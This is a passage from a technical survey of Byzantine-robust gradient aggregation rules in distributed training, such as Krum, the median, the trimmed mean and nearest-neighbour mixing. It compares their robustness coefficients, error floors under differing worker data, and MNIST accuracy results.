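The median's new constant for noise of any shape is 0.75, up from the published 0.16, so a large part of the gap between 0.16 and the 2.5 for normal noise came from the proof rather than from rare large values. The ranking of the rules also depends on the criterion. MDA has the best published λ but the worst κ in the table, probably because the conversion is loose.

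### Krum and Multi-Krum

For Krum, Bareilles and colleagues use much the same two steps as the alternative argument given earlier. They bound the selected gradient's score and then its distance from the honest average, which gives the factor (√2 + 1)², about 5.8. This is a small improvement on the constant of 6 in *Fixing by Mixing*.

For Multi-Krum, the proof adds that at most f of the m averaged gradients can come from outside the honest group, so their influence shrinks as m grows. With m = n − f, the bound is

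κ* ≤ ((n − f)/(n − 2f)) · (√((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f))².

With 51 workers and f = 12, the upper bound for Multi-Krum is no better than Krum's until m reaches 27, and then falls to 5.3 at m = 39. The lower bound is 1.8 for both Krum and Multi-Krum with m = 39, so the true coefficients could be several times smaller than the upper bounds. The theory therefore does not prove that Multi-Krum is more robust than Krum.

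The gap is widest when Byzantine workers are rare. With f = 0 and m = n, Multi-Krum is the plain mean and its coefficient is zero, but the upper bound is 1.

Bareilles and colleagues give the first direct bound on κ for Multi-Krum, though they describe it as the first proof that the rule is robust. The supplement to AGGREGATHOR already contained a proof that Multi-Krum is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, with the gaps described earlier. Farhadkhani and colleagues had also proved that the version with the extra neighbour is a resilient averaging rule. For 51 workers, f = 12 and m = 39, their λ is 0.68, which converts to κ ≤ 36. The 2026 result from Bareilles and colleagues lowers this bound to 5.3.

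### Rules that fail the criteria

Both criteria require that if the whole honest group sends the same vector, the rule outputs that vector. Some plausible rules fail this test, including *comparative gradient elimination*, which averages the n − f shortest vectors. If five honest workers send 1 and two Byzantine workers send 0, it keeps both zeros and three of the ones, and outputs 0.6.

Centered clipping with a fixed radius τ fails for another reason. Its output moves by at most τ in each pass. If the previous output was 0.9, τ is 0.5 and all seven workers now send 5, the rule outputs 1.4 after one pass. The honest variance is zero but the error is 3.6, so no finite κ or λ satisfies the inequality. More passes do not help in general, because l passes move the output by at most lτ and the honest vectors can be farther away than that.

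Farhadkhani and colleagues left it unclear whether centered clipping could meet their criterion under standard assumptions. This example shows that it cannot with a fixed radius and a fixed number of passes. They report that it can achieve λ = 20√10 · f/n when f is below n/9.7, using a radius based on the honest variance and a known bound on the initial error.

Clipping can fail these criteria and still work well in training. The criteria apply to each round in isolation, whereas clipping relies on the previous output being close to the new honest average. In the experiments of Farhadkhani and colleagues on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, clipping did well against all four attacks with μ = 0.9, but with μ = 0.99 it did poorly when Byzantine workers used false labels.

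### When honest workers hold different data

If honest workers hold different data, their gradients disagree even when each worker uses all its examples. There is also no longer a single distribution to learn, so the server instead tries to minimise the average loss of the honest workers.

Let ζ² again bound the average squared distance between an honest worker's full gradient and the honest average. Allouah and colleagues first consider workers that compute full gradients, with a learning rate of 1/L. The server returns the model at which the aggregated vector was shortest. After T rounds, the squared norm of that model's gradient is at most

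4κζ² + 4L(Q(w₀) − min Q)/T,

where Q is now the honest workers' average loss. This bound holds with certainty, and the server knows which model to return, unlike in several of the earlier guarantees. But the first term does not shrink, however long training runs.

Part of this error is unavoidable because Byzantine workers can behave exactly like honest workers with unusual data. Suppose each of seven workers has the loss (w − cᵢ)²/2, with cᵢ = 0 for five of them and cᵢ = 1 for the other two. If the five workers with cᵢ = 0 are the honest ones, the best parameter is 0. If the honest workers are instead the two with cᵢ = 1 and three of the others, the best parameter is 0.4 and ζ² is 0.24. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, so its answer must be at least 0.2 from one of the two solutions. In that case, the squared gradient of the honest workers' average loss is at least 0.04,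 which is ζ²/6 with ζ² = 0.24.

In general, this example gives an error of at least fζ²/(4(n − 2f)). The trimmed mean guarantees a long-run error of at most 4fζ²/(n − 2f), which is 16 times this lower bound. Krum and the median can do much worse when Byzantine workers are rare. With 51 workers and f = 1, the trimmed mean has κ* = 1/49, but the median has κ* = 1 and Krum's coefficient is at least 1. Krum and the median can ignore almost half of the honest workers even if nobody attacks.

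### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

A server can average groups of the workers' vectors before applying a robust rule, so that each input represents more of the data. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed *bucketing*, in which the server randomly divides the vectors into small groups and passes the group averages to the rule. Suppose six honest workers send 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, which have a variance of 0.25. If the server pairs them at random, every pair averages 0.5 with probability 0.4. Otherwise the averages are 0, 0.5 and 1, with a variance of 0.17. The expected variance falls to 0.1, but an unlucky grouping leaves two thirds of the original variance.

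Bucketing also increases the share of corrupted inputs. Grouping 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, into buckets of two produces nine averages, of which four may be corrupted. Allouah and colleagues, who designed a competing method, object that bucketing's guarantee holds only on average over the random groupings.

Their own method, *nearest-neighbour mixing* (NNM), involves no randomness:

1. For each submitted vector, the server finds the n − f vectors nearest to it, including the vector itself.
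2. It replaces the vector with their average.
3. It applies an ordinary robust rule to the n averages.

Any two groups of n − f vectors share at least n − 2f members, so their averages differ in at most f of the vectors included. If f is small compared with n, the honest workers' averages are close together even when their original vectors were not. The server needs time of order n²d, as it does for Krum.

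The table shows the effect on the three sets of seven gradients used earlier:

| Rule | Usual gradients, attackers send −10 | Usual gradients, attackers send 0.61 | Scattered gradients, attackers send −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of honest gradients | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| Krum | 1.1 | 0.61 | −1.5 |
| Krum after NNM | 0.98 | 0.74 | −0.8 |
| Median | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Median after NNM | 0.98 | 0.84 | −0.8 |

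Mixing brings Krum closer to the honest mean every time, but it makes the median worse in the last two columns. When false vectors are among the honest ones, mixing lets them affect the honest workers' averages.

Allouah and colleagues prove that NNM changes a rule's coefficient from κ to at most

κ′ = (8f/(n − f)) · (κ + 1).

If κ stays bounded, κ′ shrinks in proportion to f/n, which is the best possible order. But because of the constant 8, κ′ can be smaller than κ only if 8f is less than n − f, whatever κ is. This requires fewer than one worker in nine to be Byzantine. With 51 workers, Krum's bound falls from 5.9 to 1.1 when f = 1, but rises from 8.4 to 23 when f = 12.

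The experiments are more favourable than the bound. Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and gave each worker a very different mix of digits. All workers used momentum. The table shows each method's accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks, averaged over five runs:

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
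| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Training without Byzantine workers reached 98.0%, so even the best combination lost 19 points. NNM also lowered accuracy in some cases. Under "A Little Is Enough", the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with NNM. But the geometric median alone fell to 57.9% when attackers reversed the signs of their gradients. The median and the trimmed mean have identical results with bucketing, probably because cutting four values from each end of a set of nine leaves only the median.

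### Matching bounds for noise and differing data

A fixed limit ζ² on the differences between workers is often unrealistic. Suppose half the honest workers have the loss w²/2 and the other half 3w²/2. They all agree that w = 0 is best, but their gradients are w and 3w, so the gap between them grows without limit as w moves away from zero. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, therefore allow the average squared difference to be as large as

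ζ² + B²‖∇Q(w)‖².

In this example, the mean gradient is 2w and the variance is w², so ζ = 0 and B = 1/2.

For smooth losses and any (f, κ)-robust rule, they prove that the average squared gradient approaches the following error floors, up to constants, at a rate of 1/√T:

| Training method | Error floor |
|---|---|
| Without momentum | κ(s² + ζ²)/(1 − κB²) |
| With worker momentum | κζ²/(1 − κB²) |

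Momentum removes the part of the error floor caused by sampling noise but does not improve the convergence rate. The rate improves to 1/T if the squared gradient norm is also at least a constant multiple of the excess loss, which rules out poor stationary points. Under this condition, similar floors apply to the loss of the final model.

The first floor connects these results with the older theory. If all workers sample the same data, ζ and B are zero, and with a small enough learning rate, the bound of Ruan and colleagues for training without momentum approaches κs². This corresponds to a gradient of length √κ · s, or s/k, which is the edge of the basin that Blanchard and colleagues described. The newer theorem proves convergence to such a basin without assuming the VN condition, but only for the average over the run.

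But the denominator still imposes a version of the condition, because the bound is meaningful only if κB² is less than 1, or B < 1/√κ = k. B is the part of the VN ratio that comes from differences in data. It does not shrink when the true gradient is long, and neither larger batches nor momentum can lower it. If B exceeds k, a rule's permitted error can be longer than the true gradient at any distance from the solution, so the update can point the wrong way. In the example with gradients w and 3w, B is 0.5. With 51 workers and f = 12, this is within the trimmed mean's limit of 1.5 but above the 0.34 that Krum's proven coefficient allows.

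Ruan and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds. They construct an aggregation rule that always makes the largest error its κ permits, in a direction that makes the errors accumulate, and show that training then stops improving at the floor. A smaller floor therefore cannot be proved from κ alone, except by improving constant factors. The constructed rule is not Krum, a median or any other rule in use, and a particular rule with the same κ may do better.

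To separate the two sources of error, they trained a network on MNIST with 17 honest workers. When the workers' data differed greatly and the batch size was 64, momentum made almost no difference, and a gap remained between the robust rules and plain averaging. When the workers' data were similar and the batch size was one, the robust rules did much worse than plain averaging, but adding momentum made them do about as well. When four of the workers were Byzantine, momentum helped under all three attacks, but the gap remained because the workers' data differed.

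### Choosing a rule by its coefficient

The coefficient κ does not reliably predict which rule will train the best model. With 17 workers and f = 4, the trimmed mean has κ* = 0.44, the smallest possible value. The proven bound for the trimmed mean after NNM is 3.6, eight times as large, yet NNM raised the worst measured accuracy from 27.5% to 79.0%. Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis, rather than a worst-case one, might explain the improvement.

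The bounds on training time are also too loose for planning. Suppose L, s and the initial excess loss all equal 1 and all workers have the same data. With plain averaging and no Byzantine workers, the theorem in *Fixing by Mixing* guarantees an expected squared gradient below 0.01 only after about two million rounds. With 51 workers and f = 12, the number rises to 280 million for the trimmed mean and five billion for Krum.

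A finite κ does not rule out the one-coordinate attack described earlier, either, since Krum has one and is still vulnerable.

The engineer must choose f without knowing how many workers are Byzantine, and the server cannot reliably measure ζ or B during an attack. The guarantee does not apply if f is too low, while setting f too high makes the rule discard honest data. For the trimmed mean with 17 workers, raising f from four to eight increases κ* from 0.44 to 8, which makes the guaranteed error floor 18 times as high.
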